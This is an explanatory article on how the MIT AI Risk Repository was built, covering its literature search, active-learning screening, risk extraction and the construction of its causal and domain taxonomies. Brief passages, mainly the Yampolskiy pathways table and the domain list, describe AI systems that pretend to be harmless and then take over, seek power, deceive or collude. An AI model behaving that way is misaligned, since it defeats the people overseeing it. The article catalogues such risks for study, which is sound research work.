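# How the MIT AI Risk Repository was made: literature search, risk extraction and best-fit framework synthesis

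## What does the AI Risk Repository contain, and what counts as one risk?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Its makers copied the risks from lists that other people had published in journal articles, preprints and institutional reports, then sorted them with two classification schemes. The current version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

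Ten researchers made the repository, and they describe how in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the journal *Patterns*. Six of them list an affiliation with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the technical and economic drivers of progress in computing. Four of those six also belong to the University of Queensland in Australia. The other four researchers come from the Future of Life Institute, MIT's computer science laboratory and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

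The team set out to fix inconsistent vocabulary. People sometimes use one name for different things, or different names for one thing, which psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies". Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as an example of one name with two meanings. In a 2022 paper on machine learning systems by Tan and colleagues, the privacy concern is that a model will leak sensitive information from its training data. In a 2024 report on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, privacy can mean freedom from government surveillance. Preventing the leak would not prevent the surveillance. Documents also use different names for the subject itself, including "risks of AI", "harms of AI", "ethical issues" and "social impacts".

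As a result, a company can publish a risk-mitigation plan that covers only a few of the risks on other people's lists, and an outside evaluator without a full list may not notice. Earlier attempts to reconcile the lists mostly relied on narrative reviews, which do not search the literature systematically. The few systematic reviews each covered a single kind of AI system, such as generative AI.

### A review of lists

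In April 2024 the team searched academic and preprint databases for documents that propose a classification of AI risks, and found more by following citations and asking experts. It copied the risk categories from the selected documents into a spreadsheet. It then took two existing classification schemes, revised them until they could accommodate the entries, and coded the entries against both. The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they arise before or after the system goes into use. The Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of hazard or harm, using seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

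None of these steps tests whether a harm occurs. An entry shows that someone listed a risk, but the database does not measure how likely or severe that risk is, a gap that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the lists are based on observed harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the latest additions include one classification derived from 499 publicly reported AI incidents and another that draws on 135 incidents with chatbots. Other lists are forecasts, and their entries appear in the same table in the same format. The Initiative, the wider MIT project that includes the repository, keeps a separate catalogue of incidents in which AI has already caused harm, according to its *About Us* page.

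### What the team means by a risk

To identify risks in the documents, the team adapted a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis glossary. It counted as an AI risk any "possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" linked to building AI or putting it to use. This definition is wide because it requires no probability and no minimum degree of harm.

Only twelve of the 74 source documents define risk explicitly, and they disagree. Seven of the twelve combine the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Two speak instead of the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in a 2022 paper on existential risks from AI, write risk as a product:

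Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The last two, a report on chatbots from the research organisation MITRE and a British government paper, come close to equating risk with the bad outcome itself. This difference affects what can count as a row in the database. If risk combines probability and severity, "disinformation" only names a harm until somebody estimates how likely and how severe it is. The team could hardly have held its sources to that standard, since 62 of them don't define risk. Twenty-seven of the documents don't even define the type of AI they discuss.

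The definition is wide, but the team still discarded 87 entries during coding, mainly because they did not fit it. One was the heading "Governance - Regulation" from Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI, which came with no explanation of how regulation was a risk. The published total still includes these 87 entries, and without them the database holds 1,638.

### From a document to rows

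Five of the authors did the copying, a step that reviewers call extraction. They drew up a template spreadsheet and refined it over several rounds, testing it on randomly selected documents and using the same rounds to bring the extractors' practice into line. Its fields included:

- the document's title, abstract, author, year and outlet
- the name and description of the risk category
- the name and description of the risk subcategory
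- the page number

After this calibration the extractors worked individually, with regular meetings to discuss problems and resolve conflicts.

The rule for filling in the fields came from grounded theory, a school of qualitative research in which analysts develop concepts from their material instead of starting with ready-made ones. Each risk went into the spreadsheet with the name and description its authors gave it, even if the extractor would have worded it differently. Readers can check the result because each entry in the public database links to supporting quotes and page numbers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

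The rule is useful because extractors who translated everything into their own terms might have merged the two senses of "privacy" before anyone could compare them. But it also means that the entries have the same weaknesses as their sources. Some entries have a full description, and others are little more than a heading.

A weaker point of the procedure is that the team did not extract the documents in duplicate, which Slattery and colleagues concede would have reduced the risk of bias or error. The page numbers make wrong descriptions easy to catch, but subcategories that an extractor overlooked have no entry to check. Since the second version, a single author has both extracted and coded the entries, taking unclear cases to the core team, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The first version had 777 entries, so about 950 of the present 1,725, more than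 half, seem to have been added this way.

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 conference paper by Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, shows what extraction does to a document. It divides its subject into six areas of risk, each with several subcategories. One of the areas is "Information Hazards". Under the extraction rules it gives three rows, which look like this without their descriptions and page numbers:

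| Risk category | Risk subcategory |
|---|---|
| Information Hazards | (none; the row stands for the whole area) |
| Information Hazards | Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information |
| Information Hazards | Compromising privacy or security by correctly inferring sensitive information |

Slattery and colleagues reproduce twenty subcategories from the paper. The repository gives each of these its own row, as it does the six categories they fall under, so the paper accounts for 26 entries.

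Some details in a source paper can be lost when its risks are entered in the repository. For example, Weidinger and colleagues label ten of their twenty risk subcategories as observed and the other ten as anticipated. They class leaking private information as observed and inferring it as anticipated. The spreadsheet fields that the repository team lists don't include one for this label, so the repository records the distinction only where a risk's description mentions it.

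### Why 1,725 entries are not 1,725 risks

In their introduction, Slattery and colleagues write of "1,725 distinct risks", but in their results section they say more carefully that the figure counts categories and subcategories as the documents present them. In the three rows above, for example, "Information Hazards" is the heading for leaking and inferring private information, not a third risk.

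Repetition across documents probably matters more. About 56% of the source documents have at least one entry about compromised privacy. The repository includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues (a 2021 preprint, the 2022 conference paper and a 2023 paper on evaluating generative AI), and the repository team describes risks in the three as "near-identical". It also includes both the 2024 interim and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report, and versions 0.5 and 1.0 of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Twenty-seven of the documents are reviews of earlier literature, so a risk can enter once through the paper that proposed it and again through a review that included it. The published procedure has no step for merging duplicates, and merging would be hard to reconcile with the rule of keeping each author's wording.

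The number of rows a document contributes also depends on how finely it divides risks. Maham and Küspert's 2023 report on general-purpose AI has three categories with three risks in each. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, a 2024 preprint by Zeng and colleagues that compares government regulations with company policies, has more than 300 categories. Not all of these can have become entries, because the December 2024 update added only about 300 entries from thirteen new documents, including this one. The spreadsheet has only two levels, category and subcategory, so the extractor probably left out the lower levels of deeper hierarchies.

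The team found no distinct risk categories in two of the selected documents: Sharma's 2024 article on the benefits and concerns of AI, and a 2023 report by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a credit-risk model. The 1,725 entries therefore come from the other 72 documents, an average of about 24 each.

It is hard to say how many different risks would remain if someone merged the duplicates. The Domain Taxonomy's 24 subdomains provide one possible count, but a single subdomain can cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons. A finer count would require deciding how similar two entries must be to count as the same risk, and neither the team's definition of risk nor its extraction rule specifies this.

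### Versions

The team calls the repository a living database and has released four versions.

| Version | Released | Entries | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 777 | 43 |
| 2 | December 2024 | over 1,000 | 56 |
| 3 | April 2025 | over 1,600 | 65 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 1,725 | 74 |

The March 2026 paper describes the repository's fourth version, which went online on 4 December 2025. There seems to be no later version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its own pages listed none in August 2026, and the repository's page still gives over 1,700 entries from 74 documents.

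The repository's totals are safer to use than the reported number of additions in each version. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced the fourth version, it reported about 200 new risk categories. The database already had over 1,600 entries, so the new total should have been more than 1,800, but the paper reports 1,725. Either the announcement rounded up or the team removed or merged some rows. Some published totals are also out of date. The Initiative's own description of its work still lists more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers, which matches the April 2025 version.

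## How did the team find and select its source documents?

The team found its first 43 source documents through a systematic review, a literature review that follows search and selection rules set in advance. It registered those rules in April 2024 in a protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans and data. That August, Slattery and colleagues called the procedure a "rapid systematic review", which shortens or drops some of the usual steps to save time. In their 2026 paper, they describe the same steps but call them a "systematic review", while still citing an article about rapid reviews to support the term. The earlier term fits better, because one person made many of the selection decisions alone and the team left 54% of the retrieved records unread.

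### Selection criteria

A document qualified if its main purpose was to propose a new framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks, and if those risks arose across several locations and industries. A review of earlier work could qualify if it proposed a classification of its own. The team excluded everything in this table:

| Excluded | Reason |
|---|---|
| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols | Pilot searches suggested they would add many results to screen but no more relevant ones |
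| Discussions of AI's impacts that name no specific risks | The team wanted risks it could classify |
| Documents about one location or industry | The team wanted broad classifications |
| Documents about one very specific AI tool, such as the image generator DALL-E | The team wanted broad classifications |
| Documents about one category of risk, such as unfair decisions | The team wanted broad classifications |
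| Documents that only cite or discuss other people's classifications | The team wanted to copy each risk from its original source |
| Documents about abstract sources of risk, or about how to assess risk | They do not classify specific risks |
| Documents in languages other than English | The team lacked the resources to obtain and translate them |

The team added two of these exclusions after registering the protocol: documents about one category of risk, and documents about sources of risk or risk assessment. Slattery and colleagues say they did this to keep only the most relevant documents. Registration is meant to stop reviewers from adjusting the rules to suit what they find, so the change is a weakness, although the team disclosed it. The exclusion for sources of risk also takes some judgement to apply. Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous,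 which sounds like a list of sources, but the team included it and used it as the starting point for the Causal Taxonomy.

The team left out specialised documents, so a risk described in them enters the database only if a general list also mentions it. Slattery and colleagues advise people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, to consider that field's own taxonomies. The exclusion also affects the team's statistics on neglected topics. About 3% of the source documents cover the welfare of AI systems, but a document devoted entirely to AI welfare would have been ineligible. The figure therefore shows how often general lists include the topic, and is a poor measure of how much people have written on it.

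### The database search

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications. A record matched if it was in English and its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of these groups:

- **AI:** "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence", "AGI"
- **Type of document:** "framework", "review", or any word beginning with "taxonom"
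- **Risk:** "risk", "harm", "hazard"

To find grey literature (material without peer review), the team ran the same search on seven preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. The databases returned a total of 13,171 records.

The terms are broad, but they can still miss relevant work because they don't include "language model", "machine learning" or "ethics", which many authors use when writing about AI risks. Stahl's 2024 article "The ethics of ChatGPT – Exploring the ethical issues of an emerging technology" is one of the most cited documents in the repository. Its title contains no term from any of the three groups, so the search could have found it only through its abstract or keywords.

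Slattery and colleagues list "overview" among their search terms, but their published search string does not contain it. If they used the published string, the search could not have matched "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a 2023 preprint by Hendrycks and colleagues, on its title alone. The preprint is in the repository, but the team does not say how they found it.

### Screening with active learning

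Two authors screened the titles and abstracts. They first separately judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because nearly all the records in the search were irrelevant and two reviewers who rejected everything would always agree.

The team used active learning to reduce the work of screening titles and abstracts. *Screening Smarter, Not Harder* (Campos, Fütterer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that reading a title and abstract takes about 30 seconds. At that speed, 13,171 records would take each reviewer about 110 hours. In active learning, a model trained on the reviewers' decisions chooses the next record to show them. After each decision, the software updates the model and ranks the unread records again. If the ranking is good, the relevant records come up early and the reviewers can stop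 before reading every record.

The team used ASReview, a free program for this kind of screening, and followed a four-phase method for deciding when to stop. *The SAFE procedure* (Boetje and van de Schoot, 2024) presents the method, which is designed to be cautious and easy for non-statisticians to use.

Each reviewer labelled a random 1% of the database records as relevant or irrelevant, for a total of 264 labels. These labels were the model's first training examples.

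The reviewers then worked separately, each with their own copy of the records. The first model had two parts, TF-IDF and a naive Bayes classifier. TF-IDF turned each abstract into a list of word weights, with high weights for words that were frequent in that abstract and rare in the others. The classifier learned from the labels how strongly each word indicated relevance, and combined the words as if they were independent evidence. The software always showed the record with the highest predicted relevance. Because relevant records were scarce, the software gave them extra weight in training by repeating them and leaving out some of the irrelevant ones.

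Under the SAFE procedure, a reviewer stops this phase when all four of these conditions hold:

- The reviewer has marked all the key papers, a set of important papers chosen beforehand, as relevant.
- The reviewer has screened at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones.
- The reviewer has screened at least 10% of all the records.
- The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

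The condition based on an estimate made little difference here. If a reviewer found one relevant record in a random sample of 132, the estimate for the full set would be about 100, and the reviewer would have to screen 200 records. The 10% condition already required screening about 1,317.

The team met every condition except the one about key papers. It had chosen four: the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, a review of risks from artificial general intelligence by McLean and colleagues, and papers by Critch and Russell and by Steimers and Schneider. Three had come up, but the model had ranked the fourth so low that it would not have appeared for several thousand more records. Slattery and colleagues don't say which paper it was, and they attribute the low ranking to "a bug with the model". It may not have been a bug, because a model that relies on word weights can rank a relevant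 abstract low when its wording is unusual. Boetje and van de Schoot included a change of model in their procedure for that reason.

The team switched to a model that depends less on exact wording. Its first part, SBERT, is a pretrained language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings, even if they share few words. Its second part, a neural network with two hidden layers, used those numbers to predict relevance. This network can learn more complicated patterns than naive Bayes, and the team trained it on the labels from the previous phase. Both reviewers found the missing key paper within the first two records, and they continued until they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row.

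As a final quality check, the reviewers looked for relevant records that they had rejected by mistake. They trained the original type of model on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked records from the previous phase, then used it to rank the records they had rejected. They reread these from the top and stopped, as before, after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Boetje and van de Schoot suggest using an independent screener for this check, but the same two reviewers did it.

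One of the two then read the full text of every record that had passed. For calibration, both read 10% of the full texts, at most about nine of the 91 the team assessed, and agreed on all of them.

### What the 95% target guarantees

Slattery and colleagues write that the four stopping conditions aim for a sensitivity of 95%. Sensitivity is the share of relevant records that the screening finds:

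Sensitivity = relevant records found ÷ all relevant records in the set

In a real review, the total number of relevant documents is unknown, because finding it would mean reading every document. The 95% is therefore a target, and the team does not report a measured value for its own search.

In the SAFE paper, Boetje and van de Schoot aim for "a reasonable percentage" of the relevant records, without promising 95%. They describe their cut-offs as examples and acknowledge that they have not compared their procedure with other stopping rules. Slattery and colleagues take the 95% figure from Campos and colleagues, who tested simpler rules on 27 finished reviews in education research. The original reviewers had already judged every record, so Campos and colleagues could replay the screening and count the relevant records each rule would have missed. One rule stopped the screening once at least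 10% of the records had been screened and an unbroken run of irrelevant records had reached 1% of the set. It found only 71% of the relevant records on average. A rule that raised those thresholds to 20% and 5% found 95%.

For 13,171 records, a run of 5% would be about 660 irrelevant records in a row, but the team stopped after 50, or 0.4%. It did read far more than the 10% minimum. All 9,343 unread records came from the databases, so the two reviewers must have read about 3,800 database records, or 29%. The closest rule in the education test, which required reading 30% of the records and a run of 1%, found 85% of the relevant records on average. The database search produced 21 source documents, so screening would have missed about one eligible document at 95% sensitivity, or about four at 85%.

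These averages probably don't apply directly to the team's search, because about 19% of the records in the education reviews went to full-text screening, compared with less than 1% of the team's database records. Campos and colleagues found that reviewers could stop earlier when relevant records were rare, which supports the team's decision to stop early.

A closer comparison is *To include or not to include?* (2026), in which Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues tested the SAFE procedure on four large sets of records about managing medication. With newer models, the procedure found every study included in the final review in three of the sets, after screening 10–11% of the records. In the fourth set, the same settings found only 87%. That set is the most similar to the AI risk search. It had 16,218 records, 0.08% of which ended up in the review, compared with 13,171 records and 0.16% for the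 team's database search. The older combination of TF-IDF and naive Bayes, which the team used, found every included study in this fourth set.

That is encouraging, but Verdonschot and colleagues knew the right answers and could see which settings had worked best, which a team in the middle of a review cannot do. Other tests have had worse results. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) examined 20 reviews and found that rules based on a run of irrelevant records often fell short. Campos and colleagues report that such rules failed to reach 95% in 39% of cases. They also expect more trouble in fields where authors use different terms for the same thing, and inconsistent terms were the MIT team's reason for building the repository.

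Screening found all four key papers, but it could still have missed many other relevant documents. If it had a 70% chance of finding each relevant paper, it would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Key papers are also a poor sample, because a well-known paper with a typical abstract is easier to find than an obscure report.

The target also covers only the records that the search terms retrieved. Documents that were not in the databases, or whose abstracts used other words, do not count as misses, so the team needed other methods to find them.

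### Citations and experts

After the full-text screening, the team used Scopus, Google Scholar and preprint servers to check every work that an included document cites (backward searching) and every later work that cites it (forward searching). These searches added 13 documents. The team also sent the preliminary list to the included documents' authors and other experts and asked what was missing. Their suggestions added nine more.

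The two methods together produced 4,192 records, and one author screened them all. Boetje and van de Schoot note that human screeners typically miss about 10% of relevant records. A second reviewer could catch some of those misses in the database search, but these records had no second reviewer.

The consultation is still open, and anyone can suggest a document by email or through a form on the website. The team also asks authors and other experts directly for suggestions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative requires only one reviewer to screen each suggestion, and lists every inclusion and exclusion in the repository's public spreadsheet. It planned quarterly updates for 2025 but released only two that year. The 2026 paper describes two review cycles a year.

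### Where the 74 documents came from

| Route | Records or documents considered | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 13,171 | 21 |
| Citation searching | 4,192, together with the first expert consultation | 13 |
| First expert consultation | counted with citation searching | 9 |
| Recommendations, May 2024 to March 2025 | 44 | 22 |
| Recommendations, March to December 2025 | 78 | 9 |

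The first three routes add up to 17,363 records. Slattery and colleagues report 17,288 unique records, so 75 were presumably duplicates. The team screened 7,945 of these and left 9,343 unread. They then assessed 91 full texts and included 43 documents. Later recommendations added another 31.

Of the final 74 documents, 21 (28%) came from the database search and 40 (54%) came from recommendations. Another team could run the same search terms but could not recreate the conversations and form submissions that produced most of the collection. The screening would also be hard to repeat exactly, because each label a reviewer assigns changes which record comes next. Lombaers, De Bruin and van de Schoot (2024) argue in *Reproducibility and Data Storage for Active Learning-Aided Systematic Reviews* that PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline the team used for its flow diagram, does not require enough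 detail to reproduce this kind of screening.

Recommendations can also introduce bias. When Boetje and van de Schoot discussed their procedure with 26 specialists, the group warned that experts asked for key papers may favour their colleagues' work. The repository team relied partly on recommendations from authors whose documents it had already selected, and citation searching tends to find work by researchers who cite one another. The first 43 documents were somewhat concentrated. Twelve had a corresponding author in the United States, eight in China, six in the United Kingdom and five in Germany, and five came from Google DeepMind or its predecessor. The English-only rule probably adds to this concentration, though work from non-English-speaking countries could qualify if it was available in English, as the eight documents from China did.

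Still, the repository would lack many documents without recommendations. Seven of the 22 documents added in December 2024 and December 2025 date from 2018 to 2023, so they already existed when the team searched the databases. One is Coghlan and Parker's 2023 article "Harm to nonhuman animals from AI: A systematic account and framework", whose title contains a term from each of the three groups. Scopus may not have returned it, the stopping rule may have ended screening before anyone read it, or the reviewers may have rejected it as too narrow.

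If they did reject it, the team later applied its criteria more loosely. Another of the December 2024 additions, Ferrara's 2024 article on "nefarious applications" of generative AI, deals only with deliberate misuse, which seems to conflict with the rule excluding documents about one category of risk. The share of recommendations the team accepted has since fallen from 50% to 12%. Slattery and colleagues do not explain the drop, but perhaps few eligible documents were still missing by then, or the suggestions fit the criteria less well.

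The updates the team describes do not include a new database search, so newer documents can now be added only if someone recommends them. A repeat search might take less work than the original, because the team already has labels for thousands of records, and Boetje and van de Schoot point out that labels from a finished review can train the model for its update.

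## How were the two taxonomies built from existing ones?

In 2024 the team sorted the repository's first 777 risk entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Reviewers who use this method start with an existing scheme, code their material against it, and revise the scheme where the material doesn't fit. The team had just collected schemes it could start from.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

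Best-fit framework synthesis combines two older methods. In framework synthesis, reviewers choose their themes in advance and sort the findings of studies into them. In thematic synthesis, which is slower, they code the studies line by line and build the themes from what they find. The best-fit method sorts findings into existing themes where they fit and creates new themes only for the rest.

Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, introduced the method by reviewing 20 studies to learn how people decide whether to take aspirin, vitamins and similar products that might prevent bowel cancer. They took 14 themes from the closest model they found, which was about women taking vitamins in Bolivia, and most of the studies' findings fitted these themes. Very few findings fitted the themes about cost and access, perhaps because most of the studies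 came from richer countries. The reviewers added themes for age, gender and the physical properties of the products, which the model lacked. In a pilot, two reviewers sometimes coded the same finding differently, which they fixed by writing a definition for each theme.

Two years later, Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, set out the steps in more detail:

1. Search for published models, separately from the search for the studies under review.
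2. Break the chosen model or models into themes and define each theme.
3. Code the studies' findings against the themes.
4. Create new themes for findings that don't fit.
5. Work out how the themes relate to each other, which gives a revised model.
6. Test the result by explaining which themes appeared or vanished, looking for contradictory cases, and checking whether the result survives without the weaker studies.

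The repository team followed the method more loosely. It did not search separately for models, but took its starting schemes from the same documents that supplied the entries. It also used only one starting scheme for each taxonomy, which matches the 2011 review. In 2013, however, Carroll and colleagues found five equally relevant papers on quitting smoking at work and merged their models because they had no evidence for preferring one. Two of their reviewers then coded every study independently, whereas a single author did the coding that produced the Domain Taxonomy. The repository team skipped the fifth step, which is reasonable for a sorting scheme. It reports none of the tests in the sixth step, although its supplement explains most of the changes it made.

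### Why one taxonomy was not enough

Some of the source documents, such as Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks, deal with how, when or why a risk arises. Others, such as Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy for language models, list hazards and harms without exploring their causes. Slattery and colleagues could not fit both kinds into one scheme because the categories differed too much in breadth. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" covers risks as different as a privacy leak and a runaway weapon, while "Noisy Training Data" is far too narrow to be a category at the same level.

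They therefore built two taxonomies and classified entries under both. A user can, for example, select the entries on discrimination and toxicity, then separate those in which developers train a model on toxic content from those in which a finished system shows such content to people.

### The Causal Taxonomy

The starting point for the Causal Taxonomy was a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts AI systems by when and how they became dangerous. The team cites the version published in 2016. Two stages and four causes give eight pathways, shown here with one of the paper's examples for each:

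| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone builds malicious software | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
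| Independently | A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals | A self-improving system pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

Slattery and colleagues chose this scheme because it was simple, comprehensive, sufficiently defined and highly cited. They report that it had 116 citations and ranked fifth among their documents, but their table of citation counts from November 2025 lists 138 citations and ranks it 17th. Yampolskiy never defines deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

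To make the scheme usable for coding, the team split the four causes into two factors, "cause" (whether the risk came from the AI system or from outside it) and "intent" (whether it was deliberate). "Timing" kept the two stages. With extra levels such as "both" and "unclear", the new version allowed 80 combinations instead of eight. One of them was an AI system that causes harm intentionally, which has no column of its own in the original. In its conversion table, the team classed everything under "independently" as unintentional, even though that column includes the system that pretends to be harmless.

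Three rounds of changes followed. In the first, three authors coded a set of entries and found "cause" too broad, since a risk's intent and timing also seemed to be part of its cause. They replaced it with "actor", whose levels were AI, human, and other or ambiguous. They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, because coders had used it only for risks without an actor. In the second round, two authors coded another set and found that two levels per factor were enough for most clearly worded entries. They reduced each factor to those two levels plus "other", which left 27 combinations. The team does not report how many entries it coded in either round.

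For the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools: people use guns to kill, but a gun is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity". It also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found too vague. Another suggestion, to record severity and probability, had to wait for future work. The final taxonomy looks like this:

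| Factor | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear |
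| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk arises before the AI goes into use |
| | Post-deployment | The risk arises once the AI is trained and in use |
| | Other | The source does not make the time clear |

The Causal Taxonomy defines AI-caused risk more broadly than Yampolskiy, who counts a cause as internal only if the system modifies itself. In the taxonomy, harmful text produced by a chatbot counts as AI-caused, so a large number of AI-caused entries does not mean that the source documents are mostly about AI escaping human control. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from people and AI systems together, and that developers now retrain deployed models in continuous cycles, which blurs the distinction between the stages before and after deployment.

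### The Domain Taxonomy

For hazards and harms, the team started with the 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. It was among the most cited, had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories, and had been through several versions. The coder compared each entry with the paper's risk descriptions. After the first round, the team added matching descriptions from the 2023 paper and the group's longer 2021 report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which discusses each risk in detail with examples.

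| Stage | Entries coded | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scheme | none | 6 | 20 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 7 | 24 |
| After round 2 | 100 more | 7 | 22 |
| After round 3 | the remaining 577 | 7 | 23 |
| Current version | later additions | 7 | 24 |

Alexander Saeri, the paper's second author, coded the entries in all three rounds. The first 100 entries led to the largest changes. Most of those that did not fit the existing categories were about AI systems that fail, behave unsafely or have security weaknesses, so the team added a seventh category for safety and capability, and a subcategory for security next to privacy. To fit other leftover entries, the team added subcategories for races between developers and for failures of governance. It also merged some of the original subcategories, including the two about leaking and inferring private information.

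In the second round, Saeri coded 100 more entries and checked the earlier ones. The team reworded labels written for language models because many documents were about other kinds of AI. Its log lists a new subcategory for AI welfare, but the previous round's table already includes "AI sentience and rights", so the team probably renamed it. The total fell by two, for reasons not given in the log. Judging by the labels, the team merged "misrepresentation and exclusion" into unfair discrimination, and lethal autonomous weapons into cyberattacks and other weapons.

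After coding the remaining 577 entries, Saeri presented the result to all the co-authors. They split "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" from the subcategory on AI systems pursuing their own goals, because that subcategory mixed how a system behaves with what it can do. The team wrote short definitions for every subcategory only in this round, whereas Carroll and colleagues had learned in their pilot to define themes before relying on the coding. Weidinger's descriptions had partly served as definitions until then, but they could not cover everything the team had added.

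The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, was added later, after the published log ends. Its description draws on a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues about AI systems that interact with each other. In one example from the report, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing the road.

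The current subdomains, with the team's definitions and two long names shortened, are:

| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment or unfair portrayal of groups |
| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Abusive, unsafe or inappropriate material |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work less well for some people |
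| 2. Privacy & security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information |
| | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Exploitable flaws in AI systems, their tools or hardware |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | Errors that a system spreads inadvertently |
| | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation that erodes shared beliefs |
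| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Propaganda, spying and censorship |
| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | AI used to build or operate weapons, including malware |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Cheating, impersonation and blackmail |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI or dependence on it |
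| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | AI taking over important human decisions |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | A few owners of AI gaining most of the power and wealth |
| | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Lost jobs, worse jobs and exploited workers |
| | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI replacing or copying creative work |
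| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Races that lead to the release of unsafe systems |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | Rules and oversight that lag behind AI |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | Energy use, materials and carbon emissions |
| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Behaviour that conflicts with what people want or value, such as seeking power |
| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could enable mass harm, such as deception |
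| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail at their task or in unfamiliar conditions |
| | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that people cannot explain or check |
| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Treatment of AI systems that might be sentient |
| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures between AI systems |

The levels of each causal factor are mutually exclusive, but the domains can overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could belong to Misinformation or to Malicious actors & misuse.

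### The starting scheme as a lens

Slattery and colleagues raise the objection that the starting scheme makes some features of the material easy to see and hides others. The Domain Taxonomy gives this objection some support. Its first six domains are Weidinger's six areas in the same order, and most of what those areas lacked went into the seventh, which therefore covers both unreliable healthcare software and the rights of sentient machines. The boundary between misinformation and malicious use also comes from Weidinger and colleagues, who drew it by the user's intent. The Domain Taxonomy therefore partly sorts risks by cause, which the Causal Taxonomy was meant to do.

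The 2022 paper was only a moderate fit. The team coded the paper's entries into 13 of the 24 subdomains, and the other 11 hold about 42% of the database's coded entries. Starting from a different paper would probably have led to different domains. For example, the review of artificial general intelligence by McLean and colleagues has entries in only four subdomains, on competition, governance, conflicting goals and lack of capability. A team that started with that review would have had to add discrimination, privacy and misinformation later. It might still have ended up with similar subdomains, but it could easily have grouped them differently, and any comparison of domain totals depends on that grouping.

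Citation counts are a weak reason for choosing a scheme, because a popular scheme may not fit the entries well. Carroll and colleagues suggest judging a framework partly by how much of the data fits it, but the team doesn't report how many of the first 100 entries fitted Weidinger's scheme. Even a good fit would have been partly circular, since three near-identical papers by Weidinger and colleagues were among the documents being coded. The smoking review did not have this problem, because the interviews and coding in its studies were not designed around the models. The fit Carroll and colleagues found was therefore real evidence for the models.

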